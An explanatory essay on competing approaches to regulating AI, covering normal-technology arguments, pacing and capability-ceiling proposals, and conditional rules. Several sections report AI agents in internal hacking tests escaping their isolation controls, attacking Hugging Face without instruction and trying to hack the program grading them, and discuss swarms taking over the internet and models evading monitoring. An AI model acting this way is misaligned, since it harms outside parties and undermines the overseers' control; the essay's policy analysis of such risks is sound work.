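If most risk arises where people use AI, the law should mostly regulate its use. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of regulators' emphasis on use over development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers. They point out that companies once competed by neglecting safety in mines, steamboats and meatpacking. Regulation ended this by making the companies bear the cost of poor safety, through inspections, liability or labels. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same approach to AI, sector by sector.

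They don't endorse every law that regulates AI by its use. They warn that a law treating all of insurance or hiring as "high-risk" may put software that decides a claim in the same category as software that only reads the scanned form. They also oppose making model developers responsible for risks that depend on how a customer deploys the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose to address catastrophic risks through resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Governments would fund research on risks, hire technical experts, build early warning systems, require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these measures as useful whatever AI turns out to be. They would also promote competition, open models that anyone can download and modify, and oversight by several regulators instead of one. They acknowledge that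 these last policies might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from. A legislature can still pay for better evidence, such as data on how criminals actually use AI.

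They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Licenses to build models, export controls and bans on open models all belong to it. If AI is ordinary, they argue, such policies make the world more dangerous in several ways:

- With fewer suppliers, many hospitals, banks and utilities would depend on the same model, and one flaw would expose them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Windows.
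- If a thief published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, a country that had relied on secrecy would have few other defenses.
- Only a few companies' employees would have the deep access that safety research requires.
- Those companies would gain economic and political power, which worries Narayanan and Kapoor more than rogue AI does.

Proponents of regulating AI as an ordinary technology doubt that legislators can compromise between guarding against a superintelligence and guarding against people who abuse AI, because the first means putting control in few hands and the second means spreading it. They also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle is less decisive than it looks, because a government that declines to restrict AI exposes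 everyone to whatever danger there is, including people who reasonably reject the ordinary-technology view.

### Railroads, clouds and talk of AGI

In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025), Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator bases a program for competition law on the same outlook. He divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He thinks policymakers focus on chips and on abuses such as deepfakes and overlook cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the market. These companies also design chips, build models and invest in other AI firms, and he says cloud providers have given firms they invested in priority over startups for computing power.

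His precedent is the American railroads, which at the start of the twentieth century also controlled 90% of the coal market. First the states and then the federal government required them not to discriminate in their pricing. He suggests similar rules for cloud companies, along with interoperability, which lets customers combine or switch services. If necessary, he also suggests structural separation, which would force a company to give up one of its businesses.

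These rules could do some good whether or not the forecasts come true, because they address harm that is already happening. They also illustrate the conflict that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Giving startups fair access to computing power helps competition, but a government could track every large training run more easily with three cloud companies than with thirty.

The AI Now Institute objects more to the effect of AGI talk on lawmaking than to particular laws. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because such a vague and large promise takes priority over everything else. In its view, this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about systems that already affect people, as though the AI race had its own momentum. It also gives technical experts authority over medicine or education at the expense of nurses and parents. The institute argues that warnings of extinction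 have much the same effect, since they also promote AI as all-powerful. After President Trump proposed at the United Nations in September 2026 to rename frontier AI "super intelligence", Sinha (2026) likewise argued in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that such language misdirects public concern and derails the law.

AI Now is right that belief in AGI can serve as a reason for inaction, but its argument is a poor account of AI law in Europe. The EU wrote most of the AI Act around present harms and added duties for the most capable models late in the negotiations. AI Now also differs from Narayanan and Kapoor about the technology. In 2025 it described AI models as shallow and their limitations as fundamental, a view that has held up poorly. Narayanan says he is not an AI skeptic, and his argument allows for very capable models.

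### Attacks that need no slow adoption

A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's network without first making the organizational changes a factory would need to adopt it. The journalist Derek Thompson raised this kind of problem in May 2026, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that AI was changing the labor market slowly, but thought its dangers in hacking and biology, some of which even developers didn't foresee, made it abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation.

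Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption. For misuse, they say, their case rests instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to prepare. They call a government intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

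- it restricts an activity because of harm that officials anticipate, especially when a milder measure would work;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse;
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

They don't rule out such measures but want a stronger justification for each added feature. They considered voluntary pre-release testing a mild step that could give defenders time to prepare, and chip export controls a modest step. The export control directive against Anthropic's models came a few weeks later, in June, and had at least the last two features.

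Their practical objection is that restrictions gain little time. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the core techniques of AI are widely known, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To extend that lead, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They cite the US government's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

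They argue that defenders have coped with superhuman hacking tools before. Fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, have long worked at a scale no person can match. Anyone can download them, and they have become core tools of defense. But fuzzers only find flaws, whereas the agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, two months after the essay, carried out an attack.

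Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk during the transition, and they want governments to pay for security testing and rewards for people who report flaws. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since a biological attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk, but it accepts that resilience policies can still be sound even if its criticism is right.

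The argument's weak point is how long resilience takes to build. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it requires many agencies to work together, which they say the US federal government does badly. If the government needs years to secure hospitals, a restriction that delays an attacker's access to a new model by four months achieves little by itself. The delay could still help if defenders used those months to repair their systems with the model, so restriction and resilience compete less than the essay suggests.

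### Research that never leaves the laboratory

The developers' scenario poses a harder problem for the argument. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods is not directly relevant. But a developer can use AI to build better AI without a hospital's approval or a customer's trust. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that automation would expand each frontier lab's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still have abilities that people would have little chance of controlling. He estimated a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence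 able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

Narayanan gave his main answer in the July keynote. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but says the phrase covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a model suggests small changes to its successor and software keeps those that work, a method engineers have used in some form for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the world's entire research community. He also argues that self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic transformation and superintelligence are separate kinds of progress, and none guarantees another. AI is much better at tasks with a checkable answer than at tasks that require judgment, so he expects automated research to make models faster and cheaper before it makes them more creative.

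His group tested this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the two papers they produced and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the study, describes agents that abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found faults, the agents added caveats instead of trying something new.

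The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that their known position could have influenced the study, and they recruited collaborators who don't all share it. The result is compatible with OpenAI's announcement weeks later that it had an AI research intern, since OpenAI meant a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction.

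Kapoor and Narayanan also appeal to Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI makes half of AI research a hundred times faster, the whole goes only about twice as fast, because people still do the other half at the old speed. If the share is nine tenths, however, the whole goes about nine times as fast. The law therefore supports their argument only while a large part of the research is hard to automate.

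It is hard to check whether a research question is good, but easy to check whether a new training method lowers a model's log-perplexity, the measure of progress that OpenAI's Pachocki favors. The main unresolved question is whether improving such scores is enough to produce much more capable models. If it is, agents with poor judgment could still drive rapid progress. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it is enough but say they will watch closely.

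Even if they are right about the speed, their legal program has a gap. Regulating by sector works when AI is used in a hospital, a bank or a car, because each already has a regulator. But a model that a developer uses only to design the next model falls outside these sectors. Of the measures they support, transparency requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protections come closest to covering such a model.

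### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says both are already failing. On forecasting, it cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that language models had passed the median member of the public and, on a linear projection, would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute the prediction, but clearly beating teams of them would. On persuasion, it cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in debates. Losing a debate does people little harm, so the experiment barely tests whether AI can persuade them to act against their own interests.

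Narayanan and Kapoor have also named developments that would weaken their case for particular policies. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work could leave regulators unable to intervene in time, and they call the adoption rate a key metric to track. They oppose restricting hacking capabilities on the assumption that advances in finding flaws favor defenders, and they say that a change in this balance would matter. Most importantly, Narayanan said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In August he and Kapoor wrote that if the obstacles to fully automated research prove easy to remove, people should expect dramatic returns. Narayanan was still defending the framework in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

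Outsiders can follow forecasting contests and surveys of AI use, but the obstacles to automated research would be overcome inside a few companies. A government would learn of this late unless it had already required those companies to report.

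## The case for regulating AI as a technology about to transform society

People who expect transformative AI soon base their case for regulation largely on the risk that governments will learn of automated AI research too late. They argue that AI's capabilities have risen quickly and that AI does a growing share of the research that raises them further. Progress may therefore outpace legislatures, courts and regulators, and some harm would be irreversible before any of them could respond. They conclude that the law should apply while a company is still developing a model, and that officials should be able to slow the company down.

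The case for controlling AI research depends more on harms being irreversible than on progress being fast. If courts could remedy any harm, lawmakers could respond to fast progress with faster courts and larger fines, and would have little reason to control research. Automated research matters because it makes the pace of progress hard to predict. While people do the research, recent progress is a fair guide to the next few years, so a legislature can plan around it. Once AI does the research, the pace may change before officials notice.

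### Rising capability

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. This supports the claim that AI progress has sped up. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The cause may therefore have been a single new method, and there is no guarantee that another will follow.

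Evidence from mathematics does not depend on anyone's choice of benchmark. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Landymore (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the proof threw mathematics into disarray because it seemed to show that AI can make discoveries by itself. The proof is about as strong as a single result can be as evidence of what AI can do at its best, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can do in AI research. Mathematicians had posed the question long before, and they can check a proof line by line. An AI researcher must also decide which questions deserve months of computing time, and agents showed poor judgment of that kind when Kapoor's group had them write research papers.

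The public also learns about the most capable models late. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models going back to 2023, including three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A regulator who tested only publicly available models would have missed all three. The newest scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

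### AI research by AI

Most of the evidence on automated research comes from AI companies, including OpenAI's estimate that agents account for about three quarters of the hours worked in its research organization. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave unusually deep access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the assessors judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

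Outsiders cannot check this judgment. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides remain very uncertain how to combine it.

Even a single doubling in the speed of AI progress would strain institutions. In the 38 months that the EU needed to adopt its AI Act, AI would advance as much as it would have in more than six years at the old pace. Runaway self-improvement, in which every gain shortens the wait for the next one, would take more than a doubling. It happens only if AI's research ability grows faster than new ideas become harder to find, and neither METR's judgment nor OpenAI's hours show whether it does.

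METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that evaluators find it increasingly difficult to measure the abilities that matter for AI research. If evaluators can't tell how capable a model is, a law that sets duties by test results will apply them to the wrong models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the development process as well, by having developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic released a first set of its own figures, but no law requires its competitors to do the same.

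### Harm that no court can undo

The main evidence for this part of the argument is the 2026 incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. During internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In his September essay, Amodei adds that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them.

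The damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a swarm with the same goals and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Six to twelve months from September 2026 is March to September 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act has an 18-month delay, so it would come too late.

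The incident shows that agents can attack an outsider without instructions, but not that a stronger swarm could keep control of the internet against defenders who also have strong AI. A botnet is also a doubtful example of irreversible harm, since engineers can clean infected machines. It does show the limit of liability, though. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as the possible harm grows beyond that amount. Other harms are irreversible, since nobody can recall a model's weights once copies are circulating or bring back people killed by an engineered disease. After a real loss of control, people could no longer correct their other mistakes either.

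Delaying AI also does irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to work on alignment. He says a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved nothing, because models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently. Studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Present models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

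Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and Narayanan and Kapoor say no one can meaningfully estimate that probability. Supporters of regulating for transformative AI reply that refusing to estimate it doesn't avoid the choice. A government that lets development continue at full speed is also acting on a guess, and if it guesses wrong it may have no chance to correct the mistake.

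### Duties before release

The proposed laws follow from these premises, and Amodei expanded his version during 2026 as evidence accumulated. In June, he compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed mandatory tests for models above a threshold of training compute. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other dangers. Either a government agency or private organizations authorized and inspected by the government would run them. The government could then block a model's deployment.

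The OpenAI incident exposed a flaw in the comparison with airplanes. An airplane kept in its hangar endangers no passengers, but those agents did their damage during internal tests. By 30 November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training and internal use as well as commercial release. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he also wanted to require companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a frontier model or start to use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents.

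Independent evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei takes this idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Testing models before internal use is hard to schedule because they change throughout training, leaving no obvious date for an inspection. Evaluators who are there every week could examine the training process itself. Anthropic has already let in some evaluators voluntarily, but it redacted parts of METR's report, so a law would have to add a right for the government to see what the public can't.

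Regulators would also need emergency powers to act quickly enough, and this is the least developed part of the program. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret. Such a process normally takes months, while a swarm of agents may need only days to cause harm. Without a law designed for such cases, the US government used export controls in June to keep foreigners away from Anthropic's strongest models, then relented after 19 days. A statute could let regulators act as quickly under better rules, for example through a short stop order that lapses unless the regulator justifies it to a court.

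### Limits on the pace

The newest part of the program would limit how fast capability grows. Amodei calls this "pacing the frontier" and distinguishes it from a pause. In November, he still thought that stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable. An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when one fails, whereas pacing would apply before any failure.

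Amodei suggests a legally required waiting period, like the 14 days Anthropic promised to wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This would directly slow the loop in which AI builds better AI, though two weeks would slow it very little.

OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed a ceiling on capability. Developers would agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For a text of *N* pieces, it is

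−(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Better predictions mean higher probabilities and a lower loss, so a limit on capability is a floor under the loss.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but found three drawbacks, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, the loss does not measure what a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it practices tasks such as coding and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a floor would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, Kaplan expects companies to find easy ways to make the loss look worse without weakening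 the model. Third, a limit on the first stage alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who do not work for a frontier developer, reach similar conclusions in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In their example of cheating, a company builds an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinitely bad. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think existing models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

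Larsen and colleagues also worry about what they call overhang. Under a ceiling, researchers keep discovering better methods that they are not allowed to use. If the ceiling ends, or one company breaks it, those methods all come into use at once, and a thief could take them earlier. Larsen and colleagues still support the ceiling, because delay now is worthwhile unless the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit. They would prefer to limit progress in training methods as well. Kaplan would also measure capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. These measurements fit the danger better than the loss does, but the last two are hard to make, and evaluators are already struggling.

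In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman turn the ceiling into a general principle. Their limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, as Constantin reported. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, dismissed OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair if the post is read as a rule, because it contains no number, but a legislature could set one.

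### Agreement between countries

A limit in one country may give another the lead. Anthropic has made the same point about companies, saying that a pause by one lab would change little except which lab leads. Downes quoted that remark when he doubted that Amodei's measures match the danger Amodei describes. Amodei therefore wants democracies to coordinate first and then to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as it can be verified. At the same time, he would block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centers, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

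These aims conflict, because Chinese leaders have little reason to accept a ceiling from a country that is trying to keep them below it, unless they fear loss of control as much as Amodei does. OpenAI puts more weight on common standards. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from 21 September, it calls for compatible national and international standards and shared ways to measure models and report incidents. Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Toda Peace Institute wants to go further and give an international body the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. It would borrow verification methods from arms control, where they had to work between rivals who did not trust each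 other.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics have noted that the people making this case run the companies they want governments to restrain. Quartz wrote that Amodei delivered an earlier warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". When Altman worried in November that AI was advancing too fast, Landymore sarcastically wished for someone who could do something about it, implying that Altman could. Investors can also take a warning that a product may overpower humanity as a sign that the product is very powerful.

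This is a good reason to discount claims that rest on a company's word, such as forecasts and private charts. It is no reason to doubt the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and little reason to doubt the break-in at Hugging Face, which METR also investigated. A company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to tell them that its agents had attacked another business.

The companies also point to sacrifices they have made for the sake of caution. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". These sacrifices are modest, and each company is assessing its own. Securing the weights better also protects Anthropic's most valuable property.

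Amodei's better answer is to accept much of the charge. He wrote in January that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and called this "the trap" because so much money makes it very hard to impose any restraint (Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). If profit distorts developers' judgment, governments have more reason to bind them by law rather than rely on their promises. Governments also have reason not to let developers draft that law, and Anthropic has promised substantial financial backing for its own legislative proposal.

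Some also suspect that strict rules would entrench the leading companies, since a startup can't afford years of audits. A compute threshold would spare most startups, and a ceiling on capability would hurt the leader most, because everyone behind it could catch up. Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he insists that companies that comply should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for one weak national law and a shield from lawsuits. Entrenchment remains a danger above the threshold, where a new competitor would need approval under standards that the incumbents had helped to write.

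The developers' record on binding law is mixed. OpenAI opposed the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic supported later transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which required much less of developers. Amodei argues that nobody then knew what form the risks would take, so strict rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He adds that most policymakers saw AI as another consumer app or cryptocurrency and would accept only disclosure. This is plausible, though the policy he defends was also the least burdensome for his company. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is greater than Amodei admits, objects that when Anthropic races toward superintelligence so that others will copy its safety practices, they also copy the racing.

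The suspicion is most justified where the companies would supervise themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could write technical tests faster than a new agency, but it couldn't compel a company that didn't join to comply. Amodei himself objects to self-regulation on the grounds that one defector is enough to put the public at risk.

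## The case for rules that hold under either forecast

People on both sides of this dispute ask legislators to accept a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's program suits a world in which AI spreads over decades, while Amodei's suits one in which a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year. A third group thinks the law should not depend on a predicted date. Its members expect some forecasts to be wrong and look for rules that would do some good, or at least little harm, whichever forecasts fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask what they think AI is, and then what they would do if they were wrong.

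### Too early to know, too late to change

The problem behind this advice is older than modern AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

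*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. The harms are now well known, but change is slow because so much else depends on the car.

AI makes both halves of the dilemma worse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among those whose risks have been hardest to manage, and a general-purpose model fits that description well. Legal institutions also tend to change more slowly than technology, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the pacing problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the result the "evidence dilemma", in which a government may lock in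 a useless rule by acting early or face irreversible harm by waiting.

Waiting for proof can even weaken the case for acting. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with an epidemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The comparison holds only if AI's harms spread quickly, which the two sides dispute.

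A model still inside a laboratory is the extreme case of the dilemma's early stage. It is easy to stop because no hospital or bank depends on it yet, but outsiders know almost nothing about it. A government can get information about a model earlier, though it can't do much about society's later dependence on it.

Collingridge himself recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing can't tell how much of it to buy. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees. That seems right for AI in 2026, when legislators know roughly which dangers to test for but not when those dangers will arrive.

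### Duties that wait for a capability

Under a conditional rule, a legislature enacts a duty now that applies only once a model reaches a stated, measured capability. AI companies already make voluntary promises of this kind, known as if-then commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons, its developer would tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) proposed such commitments as a stopgap until governments finished writing regulations.

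A rule triggered by a capability is attractive because it contains no date. If the capability arrives in 2027, the duty starts then, and if it never arrives, the rule requires little beyond the testing. People with opposite forecasts can therefore vote for the same rule. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that capabilities are practical triggers because they are easier to evaluate than risk. Risk also depends on who uses the model and what defenses they face.

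Conditional rules depend on measuring what models can do, so their supporters also want governments to invest in their own testers and in reports from developers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a requirement that lists certain capabilities, specifies the tests for them, and makes developers report whenever a model shows one. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not require companies to run particular tests or report particular capabilities.

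Officials would also need standby powers, which a legislature grants in advance for use only under stated conditions. *Taking control* (2023), from the alarmed side of the debate, proposes something similar. It calls for a global cap on training compute and, if governments won't impose one yet, for building the institutions that could impose it later. Its supporters would consider institutions without a cap a poor second best, but a skeptic might accept them, expecting that nobody will ever need the cap.

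### Policies sorted by their dependence on a date

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by four researchers at the American research organization RAND who used language models to draft most of the text, divides policies into two categories. One is "robust-across-scenarios" investments, which are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some method nobody uses today. For governments, these are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. The researchers expect these investments to last because they build institutions and do not depend on one technical design.

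"Timeline-contingent" strategies make sense only if a particular forecast is right. Examples are aggressive near-term safety requirements, which depend on transformative AI being close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which depends on it being far off. The researchers don't reject such strategies, but they want governments to state openly which forecast they are relying on and revisit it as evidence comes in.

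They also match the timing of each kind of policy to the evidence that matters for it:

| Kind of policy | What should determine its timing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Capabilities that a model has demonstrated, before deployment | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern once it exists, even if nobody sells it |
| Research, infrastructure and talent | No forecast; support should be continuous | Programs take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is costly |
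| Jobs and training | Observed changes in employment, wages and productivity | Officials can measure these, but must build the systems for helping workers years ahead |

The RAND researchers suggest concrete triggers for reassessing a forecast, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. It is hard to judge whether OpenAI has reached that point, because agents work most of the hours there but people still do most of the planning. Two officials could look at the same data and disagree about whether the trigger had been met.

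The researchers are therefore wary of "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would use indicators to structure a continuing assessment, without committing to a response in advance. Supporters of conditional rules disagree, because they consider the advance commitment essential.

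Calling these preparations "robust" is also an overstatement. The researchers concede that many of them may not be ready in time under the shortest credible forecasts. A testing agency that needs three years to hire its staff would be ready in late 2029, after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

### How likely transformative AI would have to be

A small calculation helps to compare a strict rule now with a conditional one. Its numbers are illustrative and don't measure anything real. Let *p* be the probability that AI soon proves transformative. Suppose a strict rule costs society *C* if AI proves ordinary and prevents a loss *L* if it proves transformative. The rule pays when the loss it can expect to prevent exceeds its expected cost:

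*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 20, the break-even probability is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A legislator could think transformative AI is very unlikely and still vote for the rule.

The result depends heavily on *L*. A loss of 200 lowers the break-even to 0.5%, and a loss of 5 raises it to 16.7%. The RAND researchers warn that people who point to a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. *C* is also easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the innovations that a rule discouraged.

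In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to limiting who can obtain powerful AI, and their objections would change both *C* and *L*. Suppose the dangers they expect from dependence on a few suppliers add 4 to *C*, the cost if AI proves ordinary. *C* is then 5, and the break-even probability rises to 20%. If enforcement is also as weak as they expect and the rule prevents only a quarter of the loss, *L* falls to 5, and the rule is justified only if transformative AI is more likely than not. They also think such limits might make a catastrophe worse, in which case *L* is negative and no probability of transformative AI would justify the rule.

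This argument is strong against bans and licenses that reduce the number of developers. It is weaker against a rule such as a duty on every frontier developer to test for hacking abilities, which would leave most of the competition in place. So *C* depends on which strict rule the legislature is considering.

### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation also needs a value for *p*, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case against such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies here too. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes the stronger objection that nobody can list the possible outcomes. If so, *L* is as doubtful as *p*. According to Croy, Collingridge rejected calculations of expected gain for new technologies on similar grounds.

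The break-even does require less than a forecast, because a legislator only has to decide whether *p* is above or below 4.8%. But experts can disagree even about that. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Those figures are on opposite sides of 4.8%, but neither can simply replace *p*, because a catastrophe is a different event from the arrival of transformative AI.

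Lohn proposes asking experts for two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. The difference between the two numbers, here 3/6, is called ignorance.

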